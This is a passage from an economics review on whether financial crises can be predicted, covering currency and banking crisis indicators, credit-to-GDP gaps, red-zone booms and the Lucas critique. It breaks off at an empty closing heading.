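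IMF loans provide a test that is closer to a real alarm. Frankel and Saravelos used income and reserves relative to foreign debt to estimate each country's probability of needing a loan. With a cut-off probability of one third for flagging a country, the model caught about three in ten of the countries that borrowed and wrongly flagged about two in ten of those that did not. Its noise-to-signal ratio was roughly 0.67, slightly worse than the 0.61 of the signals approach in the Asian test. The model also had an advantage that the signals approach lacked in 1997, because it was fitted to the same crisis it was tested on.

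### A 1999 equation, ten years later

Matthieu Bussière, an economist at the French central bank, avoided this problem by using an equation he had published with Christian Mulder in 1999. They had estimated it on the crises of 1994, 1997 and 1998. Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, left every coefficient unchanged and applied the equation to 19 emerging markets:

index = −20.78 − 0.38·D + 0.28·S + 1.67·C

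D is the percentage by which the real exchange rate fell over the previous four years, so it is negative if the currency appreciated. S is short-term foreign debt as a percentage of reserves, and C is the current account deficit as a percentage of output. The index measures exchange market pressure between September and December 2008.

In Hungary, short-term debt was 102 percent of reserves and the current account deficit was about 5.4 percent of output. Without the exchange rate, the equation gives

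−20.78 + 0.28 × 102 + 1.67 × 5.4 = 16.8

The equation's full prediction for Hungary was 24.4. The remaining 7.6 points come from past real appreciation, which must have been about 20 percent. Hungary's actual index was 16.2, so the equation correctly warned of pressure but overestimated it.

The table shows some of the other results. Rank 1 is the most pressure.

| Country | Actual index | Predicted index | Actual rank | Predicted rank |
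|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 37.0 | 15.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Russia | 28.0 | −12.7 | 2 | 16 |
| Brazil | 27.1 | 21.9 | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | 20.4 | −4.0 | 4 | 11 |
| Turkey | 19.5 | 27.4 | 6 | 1 |
| Hungary | 16.2 | 24.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Malaysia | 8.6 | −44.0 | 14 | 19 |
| Venezuela | −17.2 | −41.9 | 19 | 18 |

Across the 19 countries, the correlation between predicted and actual values is about 0.6, and the rank correlation is 0.42. That is a respectable result for an equation with three variables and coefficients from the 1990s. Countries' pressure in 2008 was unrelated to their pressure in any of the three earlier episodes, so the equation did more than list the countries that always have crises.

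With so few countries, however, one or two make a large difference to the correlation. Excluding Venezuela, which had currency controls and came out last, lowers it to 0.40, while excluding Russia raises it to 0.66. The result may also reflect selection, because Bussière was defending early warning systems and chose to test his own equation after the crisis. Other equations from the 1990s might have done worse.

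Russia is the most troubling miss. The equation ranked it among the safer countries, but only Poland came under more pressure. Russia's oil exports had brought it a current account surplus and large reserves, both of which lower the predicted index, but the oil price collapsed in the second half of 2008. An equation based on the balance of payments in good times cannot show how quickly such a surplus might disappear. The prediction for Malaysia was off by more points, but the country came under relatively little pressure, so this error would have done less harm.

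The equation also underestimated the crisis as a whole. The average index was 13.7, compared with a prediction of −2.3. Bussière suggests that this was because the crisis was global and spread between countries, which the equation does not take into account. The equation gave useful information about which emerging markets were more exposed, but did not indicate that they were all about to come under unusual pressure.

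### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Rose and Spiegel, 2009 | Frankel and Saravelos | Bussière |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 107, rich and middle-income | Up to 156, rich and poor | 19 emerging markets |
| Damage | Four outcomes combined | Six measures, tested separately | Currency and reserves |
| Main period of damage | January to December 2008 | September 2008 to March 2009, and mid-2008 to mid-2009 | September to December 2008 |
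| Date of indicators | 2006 or earlier | 2007 or earlier | First half of 2008 |
| Crises used to estimate the model | 2008 | 2008 | 1994, 1997 and 1998 |

Frankel and Saravelos believe that the period over which output is measured matters most. The crisis became severe only in September 2008 and continued into 2009, so figures for calendar 2008 mix the end of a boom with the start of a collapse. In Rose and Spiegel's figures, output in 2008 grew by 5.6 percent in Russia and 3.7 percent in Lithuania. But from mid-2008 to mid-2009, both countries had among the ten largest falls in output. An indicator that correctly flagged either country would have looked wrong in the calendar-year data.

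The period cannot be the whole explanation, because some researchers found an effect of reserves in 2008 alone. Rose and Spiegel cite work by Marcel Fratzscher, who looked only at exchange rates. In his data, the currencies of countries with below-average reserves lost an average of 23 percent against the dollar, compared with 7 percent for the others.

So Bussière is probably right that the choice of outcome matters at least as much. Poland came under more currency pressure than any other country in his sample, but its output was among the ten best of 64 countries in Frankel and Saravelos's data. The fall in its currency may have helped by making Polish exports cheaper. Across all the countries in their data, the correlation between the change in the currency and the change in output was only 0.17. If the outcomes are so weakly related, combining them into one hidden variable will obscure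 indicators that are good at predicting only one of them.

The choice of countries matters because reserves protect some economies more than others. A country whose banks and companies owe dollars needs dollars when foreign lenders withdraw their money, and its central bank cannot print them. Because the United States can, its small reserves are little evidence of how vulnerable it is. Rose and Spiegel's sample includes all the rich countries, while Bussière's consists of emerging markets, where reserves should matter most.

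Bussière also had the most recent data. Figures from the spring of 2008 can reflect weaknesses that had not yet appeared in 2006, but a government using them would have only a few months to repair its banks or build up reserves. His result shows the indicators can rank countries shortly before a shock, which is less useful than a ranking two years ahead.

Even the studies that favour the older indicators disagree about individual countries. Frankel and Saravelos's model of currency pressure came close for Russia, where Bussière's equation failed. For Hungary, their model badly underestimated the pressure and missed the crisis, while Bussière's equation overestimated the pressure and gave a false alarm. The results probably differ partly because the studies treated IMF loans differently. These loans raise a country's official reserves, so a country in serious trouble can appear to have lost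 little. Frankel and Saravelos corrected for this by assuming that countries with IMF loans would otherwise have lost all their reserves, which made Hungary's crisis look much worse.

### Where the crisis began and where it spread

Frankel and Saravelos say they studied "the victims of contagion, not the originators". The distinction matters because the crisis began and spread in different ways. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, defaults on American subprime mortgages brought down funds and lenders in the United States and Europe in 2007. After Lehman collapsed in September 2008, money suddenly stopped flowing across borders, and the crisis reached emerging markets.

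Reserves and short-term foreign debt are natural indicators for this later stage. Economists had adopted them because of earlier crises in which foreign lenders suddenly left, as they did again in 2008. To be useful, the indicators only had to show which countries could repay those lenders, whatever their reasons for leaving.

A finance minister in Poland or South Korea could have learned something from the older indicators in 2007, but they were of little use for predicting that the crisis would start in the United States. Frankel and Saravelos left out house prices and financial regulation because the earlier literature on international crises had not used them as warning indicators. This was a fair way to test that literature, but it meant their list could not have pointed to the American housing market.

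The IMF's 2009 back-test covered countries that the others had neglected. The new version of the Vulnerability Exercise for rich countries flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland using 2006 data, which suggests that the relevant figures existed. But the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office warns that staff designed this version with hindsight.

A rough calculation shows how much hindsight can help. Suppose researchers have 60 candidate indicators, about as many as Rose and Spiegel tried, and each flags a fifth of all rich countries at random. The chance that a particular indicator flags all three of these countries is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 38 percent. Researchers who can also combine indicators and adjust thresholds have many more chances to succeed.

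IMF staff had good economic reasons to choose indicators of housing and banks, but those reasons had become much more obvious by 2009. The evaluators also do not report how many other rich countries the framework would have flagged. The result would be impressive if it had flagged three countries out of thirty, but hardly any better than tossing a coin for each country if it had flagged fifteen.

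A more convincing test would set the thresholds using only crises from before 2006, such as those in the Nordic countries around 1990, and then apply them to the 2006 data. Researchers could not then adjust the thresholds to fit 2008, but they could still choose indicators they already knew had mattered, unless they used a list published before the crisis.

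## Do credit and asset prices show that a crisis like 2008 is predictable?

Credit and asset prices gave a useful but imprecise warning before 2008. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues found in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022) that when both have risen fast for three years, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three is about 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. Their study came long after the crisis, but Borio and Lowe had already proposed combining the two measures in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002), which they wrote at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks.

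### What the BIS proposed in 2002

Borio and Lowe started from the signals approach of Kaminsky and her co-authors, most of whose indicators measured change over 12 months. They thought that weaknesses build up over several years, so they measured how far the ratio of private credit to output had risen above its trend, which they called the credit gap. They did the same for share prices, corrected for inflation. They computed each year's trend only from data up to that year, because a central bank has no later data when it decides whether credit is too high.

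Their data covered 34 rich and middle-income countries, with 38 banking crises between 1970 and 1999. They judged the best combination of indicators to be a credit gap above 4 percentage points and share prices more than 40 percent above trend.

| Horizon | Credit gap alone: crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | Credit and share prices: crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
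| 1 year | 79% | 0.24 | 42% | 0.13 |
| 2 years | 79% | 0.21 | 53% | 0.08 |
| 3 years | 79% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.06 |

At the one-year horizon, the credit gap alone gave false alarms about 18 percent of the time, and adding share prices cut this to less than 5 percent. Looking at several years of lending also helped a great deal, since a rule based on a single year's credit growth caught 74 percent of crises at best, and its ratio of 0.47 was about twice that of the credit gap.

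These ratios look far better than those for currency crises, but Borio and Lowe counted more generously. They counted a crisis as caught if there was a single signal, even one in the year of the crisis itself, when it would be too late to prevent anything. Kaminsky and her co-authors had counted every pre-crisis month without a signal against the indicator. Borio and Lowe also chose their thresholds using the same crises on which they measured success.

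The combined rule missed several crises in South-East Asia and Latin America, where share prices had not boomed. Borio and Lowe suspected that property prices had mattered more there. They would have preferred to use property prices for every country, because property is the usual collateral for bank loans, but few countries had long enough records.

This gap in the data was crucial for the United States. American share prices were far above trend during the dot-com boom but below it a few years later, so the 2002 rule would probably have given no signal in 2006. It would have given one if it had included property prices. The United States passed both thresholds as early as 2001 on an index of house prices in ten large cities, but only in 2005 on a less volatile national index.

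BIS economists added property prices only after the crisis had begun, but they set the new thresholds on data ending in 2003 and applied them to the following years. This is close to the test that the IMF's framework for rich countries never had. The rule flagged nine of the 14 rich countries whose governments took emergency measures to support their banks in 2008. It missed Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. German and Swiss banks had lost money abroad, which an indicator of domestic credit cannot show. The rule also flagged two of the four remaining countries, Denmark and New Zealand. A later list of crises includes one in Denmark in 2008, so that warning was probably right. Still, four countries are far too few to measure a false alarm rate.

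### Who listened

People outside the BIS heard its concerns before the crisis. *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (Borio and White, 2004) set out what those concerns implied for central banks. Borio and William White, the BIS's economic adviser, had presented the paper at the Jackson Hole conference in August 2003, two years before Rajan's speech there. Fitch, a credit rating agency, was using a version of the BIS indicator by 2005.

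Central banks mostly did not act on White's warning. According to Balzli and Schiessl (2009), in *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear*, they preferred the view of Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006. Greenspan doubted that a central bank could recognise a bubble in time and favoured repairing the damage afterwards. Wolf (2008), in *Lessons to be learnt from the financial crisis*, also wrote that the BIS had long warned of unrestrained credit growth. Both articles appeared after the crisis had made White look right, and journalists rarely profile people whose warnings came to nothing. But the BIS papers of 2002 and 2003 show that the warnings were made before the crisis.

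Part of the disagreement was about inflation. Most central bankers believed that stable consumer prices also helped keep the financial system stable. Borio and Lowe partly agreed but noted that dangerous booms can develop while inflation is low. In Japan, consumer prices hardly rose between 1986 and 1988, yet share prices nearly tripled from the end of 1985 to mid-1989. A central bank that raises interest rates only when inflation rises will do nothing about such a boom.

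Borio and Lowe also saw why a central bank might hesitate to act on a warning even if it believed it. If the bank raised rates to restrain credit and the danger turned out not to be real, critics would attack it for abandoning its inflation target. Borio and Lowe thought bank supervisors could act on weaker evidence, because tightening the rules for banks by mistake would probably draw less criticism.

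### How the credit-to-GDP gap works

After 2008, the credit gap became part of international bank regulation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the standards, recommends it as a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up during a credit boom and may use to absorb losses later. Under the committee's guide, the buffer starts when the gap exceeds 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum, 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, when the gap is 10 points. National regulators can depart from this formula.

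Credit here means all loans and bonds owed by households and non-financial companies, whoever the lender is. The calculation needs a trend, and the standard method is the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If cₜ is the ratio of credit to output in quarter t, the filter chooses the trend values Tₜ that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (cₜ − Tₜ)² + λ Σ [(Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ) − (Tₜ − Tₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows when the trend is far from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend follows the data exactly and the gap is always zero. If λ is very large, the trend is a straight line. Economists who study business cycles with quarterly data usually set λ to 1,600. The Basel gap uses 400,000 because credit booms last much longer than business cycles. The regulator repeats the calculation every quarter with the data available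 so far. If credit is 160 percent of output and the latest trend value is 150 percent, the gap is 10 points.

Several economists think this trend is unreliable. Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2021) describe the dispute in *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*. James Hamilton argues that the filter creates patterns that are not in the data, and he has proposed a different method. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman defended the filter for measuring credit gaps, and Hamilton and a co-author replied that it is inadequate even for that.

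Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl raised the more practical objection in 2011 that the latest estimate of the trend, the only one a regulator can act on, may change a lot when more data arrive. They found that various methods would have shown excessive US credit in late 2001 and mid-2003, but that the excess disappears in later estimates. They counted both signals as false alarms and calculated that acting on them would have reduced lending substantially.

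This objection is weaker than it looks in the American case. Credit in the United States kept growing fast after 2003, and recalculating the trend with those later figures raises its value for 2003 as well. Credit in 2003 therefore seems more normal partly because of the boom that followed. A government that had tightened the rules in 2003 would have been four years early, which may be better than not acting. But Edge and Meisenzahl are right that a regulator cannot treat the current gap as a precise measurement.

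The choice of λ is also open to question. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, tested it on almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that a much lower λ, which makes the trend more flexible, predicts crises best. The 2008 crisis did not drive this result. A stiff trend also stays high for years after a long boom, so a new boom can start while the gap is still negative.

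Beltran and colleagues compared five ways of computing the trend, using 33 countries and 39 crises. They set each method's smoothness and warning threshold on data for rich countries up to 2004, then tested it on the crises of 2007 and 2008. The Hodrick-Prescott filter did best for a policymaker who minded missed crises and false alarms about equally. A moving average was better for one who mainly feared missing a crisis, and a simple growth rate for one who mainly feared false alarms. A policymaker who strongly dislikes false alarms should wait for a gap of 12 to 14 points, three times the threshold that Borio and Lowe had preferred. Credit gaps predicted crises much less well in emerging economies, which suggests that regulators there should not rely on them.

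### When credit and prices rise together

Henry Paulson, Timothy Geithner and Ben Bernanke led the American response to the 2008 crisis. Greenwood and colleagues cite all three as believing that such crises are largely unpredictable. The evidence from credit growth alone gives this view some support. In 2012 Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor showed that fast credit growth tends to come before financial crises, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in a year's credit growth raised the probability of a crisis over the next five years by 2.8 percentage points. Greenwood and colleagues got nearly the same result with their own data.

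They then looked at what happens when credit and asset prices boom together, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, which include 50 crises. They put a country in the "red zone" if its debt growth over the past three years is in the top fifth of all cases and its asset price growth over the same period, corrected for inflation, is in the top third. They measure this separately for businesses, using share prices, and for households, using house prices. A country-year in the table is one country in one year.

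| | Business red zone | Household red zone |
|---|---|---|
| Debt growth over three years | More than 9.0% of output | More than 7.6% of output |
| Asset price growth over three years | Shares up about 30% or more | Homes up about 14% or more |
| Country-years in the zone | 75 | 114 |
| Crisis within one year | 13% | 14% |
| Crisis within two years | 27% | 26% |
| Crisis within three years | 45% | 37% |
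| Crises with a red zone in the three years before | 20 of 50 | 21 of 44 |

The risk of a crisis is higher when fast debt growth and a share price boom occur together than when either occurs alone. When business debt grew just as fast but share price growth was in the bottom third, the probability of a crisis within three years was 19 percent. When share prices boomed but debt growth was only average, it was 11 percent. The usual explanation, which goes back to Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, is that lenders and investors become too optimistic, so credit is easy to get and pushes up prices. The higher prices then seem to justify more lending, until the optimism proves wrong.

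Even so, most red-zone years were not followed by a crisis within three years, the period the researchers allowed. At least one of the two zones applied in 170 country-years, and a crisis began within three years of 61 of them, or 36 percent. Some of the false alarms were merely early. The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms.

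The probability was much higher, at 79 percent, when businesses and households were both in the red zone. But this happened in only 19 country-years, including Japan in the late 1980s and Spain and Iceland from 2005 to 2007. Those years preceded only seven crises, so the true probability could easily be much lower.

A red zone of either kind came before 32 of the 50 crises, so the measure missed 36 percent of them. Greenwood and his co-authors also tried a looser "yellow zone", with debt growth in the top two fifths and asset price growth in the top two thirds. This caught 41 of the 50 crises, but a crisis followed only 20 percent of the time. A regulator who responded to every yellow zone would have been on alert in about 40 percent of all country-years. Of the nine crises that even the yellow zone missed, seven came soon after an earlier one, before credit had time to boom again, as in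 Japan in 1997 and Portugal in 2014. A country that has just had a crisis evidently needs different indicators.

### Could anyone have known in 2006?

The red zone's thresholds come from the whole sample, including years that a forecaster in 2006 could not have seen. The researchers therefore recalculated them for each year using only earlier data, and the effects were somewhat weaker but still large. The business red zone raised the probability of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 under the original thresholds. For the household red zone, the increase fell from 30 points to 24.

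They also repeated the analysis with data only up to 2000, to check that the 2008 crisis did not explain the whole result. The business result hardly changed, and the household result became stronger. When they set the thresholds on pre-2000 data as well, the results were modestly weaker, because those thresholds were lower and picked out milder booms. An economist in 2000 could therefore have found the same basic pattern.

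The researchers still had a subtler kind of hindsight, because they already knew that household debt and house prices were central to the 2008 crisis. However, Borio and Lowe had combined credit with asset prices in 2002 and had wanted to include property, so the general idea was available before the crisis, even if nobody had tested this exact version.

Foreign booms turned out to be informative too. In one version of the model, the increase in the probability of a crisis within three years, in percentage points, is

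increase = 18.3·R + 116·G

R is 1 if the country is in the business red zone and 0 if not, and G is the share of all countries in that zone. In 2001 Israel was the only one of 33 countries in the zone, so its increase was 18.3 + 116/33, or about 22 points. Denmark was in the zone in 2007, when 32.5 percent of the countries were, so its increase was 56 points. Germany, which had a crisis in 2008, was far from a red zone in 2007, but the model with both sectors gave it a 37 percent chance of a crisis because so many other countries were in red zones.

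This might fix the main failure of the BIS indicator, which missed Germany because it measured only domestic credit. But since 1980 only three worldwide surges have occurred in the business red zone and two in the household one, so the estimate for G depends on very few separate events, even though each affected many countries. For the United States, the same approach gives a crisis probability that rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. The model was fitted to data that included the 2008 crisis, so a forecaster in 2006 would not have got exactly these numbers.

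### Tipping points and machine learning

Some researchers have looked for a warning sign that requires no theory of what causes crises. Ecosystems and climate systems often recover more slowly from small shocks when they are close to a tipping point. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, and this increase in autocorrelation can serve as a warning.

Financial markets seem not to follow this pattern reliably. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined three American and two European stock indexes and found no such slowing before the major crashes of the past century. Price swings did grow, but the researchers cautioned that this signal could also produce false alarms. In 2019 Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang found some slowing before the crash of 1987 but mixed results for the crises of 1997, 2000 and 2008. One likely reason is that traders profit from any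 predictable pattern in prices and so remove it, which doesn't happen in fish populations or forests. A stock market crash also differs from a banking crisis, so these results are weak evidence about slower-moving quantities such as credit.

Machine learning, which lets a computer search for complicated combinations of indicators, has had mixed results. In 2019, Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz compared several such methods with an ordinary logit regression. The machine-learning models fitted past banking crises extremely well, but the logit predicted later ones better. When Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues used data for 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, most of their machine-learning models beat the logit. The most useful predictors were credit growth and the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The much longer history may have helped, since flexible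 models need many examples and crises are rare. Neither study suggests that a better algorithm can make up for the small number of crises.

The American bank failures of 2023 had causes that credit indicators were not designed to detect. Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which had little risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and depositors rushed to withdraw them. Neither the credit gap nor the red zone includes banks' losses on bonds or their share of uninsured deposits. A supervisor could find both in individual banks' financial reports, and Reinhart and her co-authors had said that better predictions of banking crises would have to come from data on individual banks.

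### Predict crises or prepare for them?

Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz think governments should not rely on warnings at all. In Money and Banking's *The mythic quest for early warnings*, they compare waiting for a warning to treating an illness after symptoms appear. They recommend immunization instead, by which they mean a financial system that always has enough capital to survive all but the very worst shocks.

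Their evidence comes mainly from measures of financial stress, such as the volatility of share prices and the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. They cite a comparison of 39 such measures by Stefano Giglio, Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt, which at best could forecast a higher chance of a severe downturn about three months ahead. In early 2007, just before the crisis, measured stress was near its lowest level. They conclude that these indexes describe current conditions and give no useful notice of what is coming. (Low volatility may even encourage investors to take more risk.)

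This is a strong argument against relying on stress indexes, but a weaker one against credit indicators. In 2006 the stress measures showed a calm market while the red zone showed a dangerous boom. Both readings fit, because borrowing is easy and investors are relaxed during a boom. The red zone also gives more notice. Before the crises it caught, its business measure first signaled 2.9 years ahead on average, and its household measure 3.7 years.

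Cecchetti and Schoenholtz raise other objections that also apply to credit indicators. Bank employees have reasons to hide risks from their managers, and banks have reasons to hide them from regulators. Financial firms also change their business constantly, so relations estimated from old data may not last. Even after a correct warning, tighter rules take time to work, and regulators have to overcome political resistance. An American regulator who restrained mortgage lending in 2002, for example, would have had to defend the decision through five years without a crisis.

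Greenwood and colleagues reply, in effect, that a warning does not have to be very reliable to be worth acting on. They assume a typical crisis destroys output worth 150 percent of one year's GDP, since economies often never return to their earlier path. The average is 145 percent in studies that allow for permanent losses. A forceful measure, such as much higher capital requirements, might make a coming crisis 30 percent less severe, but reduce GDP by 1 percent for two years if the alarm is false. Acting on a correct alarm would then save 45 percent of a year's GDP, and acting on a false one would cost 2 percent.

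Under these assumptions, acting on the red-zone warnings in the researchers' historical sample would have saved about 14 years' worth of output in total across the 32 crises they preceded. Acting on the false alarms, which occurred in 109 country-years, would have lost about two years' worth. The researchers calculate that a government should ignore nearly all warnings only if it believes the same measure would reduce the damage of a crisis by about 2 percent or less.

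The weak point is the 30 percent figure, which is an illustration rather than an estimate. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has rigorous figures for how much early action reduces the harm of a crisis. They show that output growth was fairly normal after false alarms, and take this as a hint that such errors may do little harm. But growth after a boom that ended without a crisis doesn't show what a government would lose by cutting the boom short.

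The same assumptions also support much of what Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want. The chance that a crisis begins in any given year is about 4 percent. If a government took the measure every year, regardless of the indicators, it would on average save 0.04 × 45, or 1.8 percent of a year's output, and lose 0.96 × 2, or 1.9 percent, so it would nearly break even. A slightly cheaper or more effective measure would be worth keeping in place permanently, and a government could still add to it when credit and asset prices boom.

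Permanent protections have so far mainly covered banks. SUERF's *Clouds on the horizon of the global economy* says that tighter regulation since 2008 has made banks better able to absorb losses, but that the biggest risks today are in other institutions, such as private credit funds. These have grown enormously, partly because of the stricter rules for banks. Regulators therefore still have a reason to watch total credit, including credit from lenders outside the banking system.

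## Does acting on a warning make the indicator stop working?

Acting on a warning can make a good indicator look worse, because the warning counts as a false alarm if the government prevents the crisis. It can also change how well the indicator predicts crises, if investors and banks behave differently once they expect the government to act. The calculation that favoured acting on red-zone warnings ignored both effects. It assumed that fast growth in credit and asset prices would predict crises just as well once governments responded to it.

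### The Lucas critique

The best-known argument that such relations will change is in Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time estimated large models on past data and used them to simulate untried policies. Lucas objected that the equations describe decisions by people and companies, and that those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore the equations.

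One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such a credit by treating every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession will withdraw it afterwards, and a company that expects this has a reason to buy now what it would otherwise buy next year. Let q be the probability that the government introduces the credit next year if there is none now, and p the probability that it keeps an existing one. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on has the following effect, relative to the estimate for a permanent credit:

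relative effect = [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)] / (r + d)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, which he sets at 0.14, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, 0.15. If companies never expect the credit but believe it is permanent once it arrives (q = 0, p = 1), the result is 1 and the standard estimate is right. If the credit typically lasts one year and then disappears for five (p = 0, q = 0.2), the result is about 4.5. In the extreme case, where the credit comes often but never lasts, the result is nearly 7.

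Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors. But he argued that good forecasts don't show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. His argument applies to early warning systems because their thresholds come from decades when hardly any government acted on such warnings. Suppose the IMF announced that it would lend to any country whose short-term foreign debt exceeded its reserves. Foreign banks would have less reason to withdraw their money when a country crossed that threshold, and they might lend more beforehand because they expected to be repaid with IMF money. The same ratio of debt to reserves would then indicate a different level of danger than it did in 1997.

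The size of such changes can't be derived from the critique. In *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, Patomäki argues against Lucas that how far people change their expectations and actions varies from case to case, so researchers have to determine it empirically. In the tax example, the standard estimate is wrong by a factor of several. But the 1999 equation that Bussière tested on 2008 still ranked emerging markets fairly well after a decade.

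### Can a crisis be both predicted and avoided?

Bussière also discusses a more radical objection, which he calls an "impossibility theorem". If people believe a warning, the government acts and prevents the crisis, which makes the warning wrong, so a warning can turn out to be right only if nobody prevents the crisis. He compares this to the Lucas critique and to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when it is used for control. The mechanism here is simpler, because it only requires the government's remedy to work, whereas Lucas's argument depends on people and companies changing their behaviour.

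Bussière replies that few people take the warnings so seriously. Interest in the models faded after the early 2000s, and few people then noticed any signals they still gave.

Even a government that believes a warning may do nothing. Borrowing reserves, reforming banks and raising interest rates are immediately expensive and unpopular, while nobody sees the harm they prevent. A government without a majority may be unable to pass reforms, and one that faces an election may prefer to wait. In 2000 Bussière and Christian Mulder added elections and measures of political stability to a standard early warning model and found that these variables had a significant effect.

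Bussière concedes that neither reply refutes the objection. If the government ignores a warning, the warning may be correct, but it prevents nothing. His better answer is to make the forecast conditional: "if a particular course of action is not taken, a crisis will happen". A doctor who says that an infection will spread without antibiotics is still right if the patient takes them and recovers.

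However, conditional forecasts are harder to check. When a government acts and no crisis follows, the forecaster can claim success whether or not there was any danger, so only the countries that did nothing provide a direct test.

### When success looks like failure

Suppose an indicator flags 100 episodes, of which 40 would end in a crisis if nobody acted. Governments act in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and prevent three quarters of the crises that would have occurred in them. There are 20 crises in the 50 episodes without action, and 5 instead of 20 in the 50 with action. Anyone grading the indicator will therefore count 25 percent of its alarms as correct instead of 40 percent. Of the 75 apparent false alarms, 15 correctly warned of crises that governments then prevented.

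Government action also worsens the noise-to-signal ratio, even though the underlying danger is the same. Suppose there were another 400 episodes without a signal, and 40 of them ended in a crisis. If no government had acted, the indicator would have flagged 60 of 420 calm episodes and 40 of 80 crises, a ratio of 0.29. With action, it flagged 75 of 435 calm episodes and 25 of 65 crises, a ratio of 0.45.

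Re-estimating the model on the new data could do harm, because an economist would then tell the next government that its risk is 25 percent, when it is 40 percent if the government does nothing. Oet, Ong and Gramlich (2013), in *Policy in Adaptive Financial Markets*, argue that regulators must keep adjusting their policies because the financial system keeps adapting. That is sensible, but anyone who updates a warning model also needs a record of what governments did, because without one, each crisis that a government prevents will make the next warning seem less urgent.

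A researcher can use such a record to tell a good indicator from a bad one. Both indicators in the table have the same overall accuracy.

| | Crisis rate where governments acted | Crisis rate where they did not | Crisis rate in all flagged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good indicator, effective action | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Weak indicator, useless action | 25% | 25% | 25% |

This comparison is fair only if the governments that acted faced the same danger as those that did not. Suppose action has no effect, but only politically strong governments act, and their risk of crisis is 10 percent while that of weak governments is 40 percent. The results would be identical to the first row. If governments act only when the danger is already obvious, effective action may instead seem useless.

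A researcher would therefore like to find something that affects whether a government acts but has no other effect on the risk of a crisis. An election date set by law years earlier is a candidate, since elections tend to delay reforms. But elections can also affect the risk directly by making investors nervous, so this comparison would be imperfect.

Some responses avoid the problem because they change the indicator itself. If a government with low reserves builds them up, it leaves the danger zone, and the model then correctly predicts no crisis. Bussière describes this as the ideal. The original signal still counts as a false alarm, however. Other responses do not show up in the indicators. For instance, banks with more capital can better withstand a credit boom, but the credit-to-GDP gap may be just as large as before.

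A forecaster can also try to allow for people's reactions in advance. Patomäki traces this idea to work published in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. In the example above, the true risk in percent is

risk = 40 − 30 × a

where a is the share of governments that act. Suppose more governments act when the announced risk is higher, so that an announcement of 10 percent moves a fifth of them and an announcement of 25 percent moves half. If the forecaster announces 25 percent, half the governments act and the true risk is 40 − 15, or 25 percent. The forecast is correct, and it has also prevented crises.

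Now suppose that every government acts if the announced risk is above 30 percent, and none acts otherwise. Announcing 40 percent then lowers the true risk to 10 percent, while announcing 10 percent leaves it at 40, so no announcement is correct. Bussière's impossibility can therefore arise even when forecasts are probabilities, but in this example it depends on an all-or-nothing response. Alarm thresholds may encourage such a response.

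### Did the reserves of the 2000s weaken the models?

According to Bussière, if governments heed the models, there should be far fewer crises, the indicators should improve, and the model should fail to explain the crises that still occur. If the indicators were simply poor predictors, their signals would be uninformative even where governments had done nothing, and we would have no reason to expect fewer crises.

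Emerging markets in the 2000s partly fit the first description. Their governments built up large reserves, and few currency crises occurred between the early 2000s and 2008. An early warning model that Bussière and Mulder published in 1999 helped to support the IMF's advice on how much countries should hold in reserve. In late 2008 even some countries with large reserves came under pressure, and some had to borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve. Bussière takes this as indirect evidence that the mechanism behind the impossibility argument was at work.

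Bussière's model did not fail in 2008, although the old indicators may have become weaker. He reports that its predictions rose by about one point for each additional point of actual pressure. A forecaster needs the reverse slope, which is how much actual pressure rises with each additional predicted point. The two slopes multiplied together equal the share of variation that the predictions account for, which was 34 percent, so the reverse slope is only about 0.35. It should have been close to 1 if the relation from the 1990s had held.

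We would expect this if reserves and other precautions had changed the relation, but there are other possible reasons. Equations estimated on a few crises usually exaggerate differences when applied to new ones, and the extremely low predictions for Malaysia and Venezuela strongly influence the slope.

The build-up of reserves is ambiguous evidence too. Russia accumulated reserves largely because it was earning so much from oil, which required no warning from a model. Many countries had also let their currencies float, so there were fewer pegs to attack. To test the impossibility argument properly, a researcher would have to compare governments that increased their reserves because of a warning with equally vulnerable governments that did not. Bussière leaves this test to others.

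### Warnings that start a crisis

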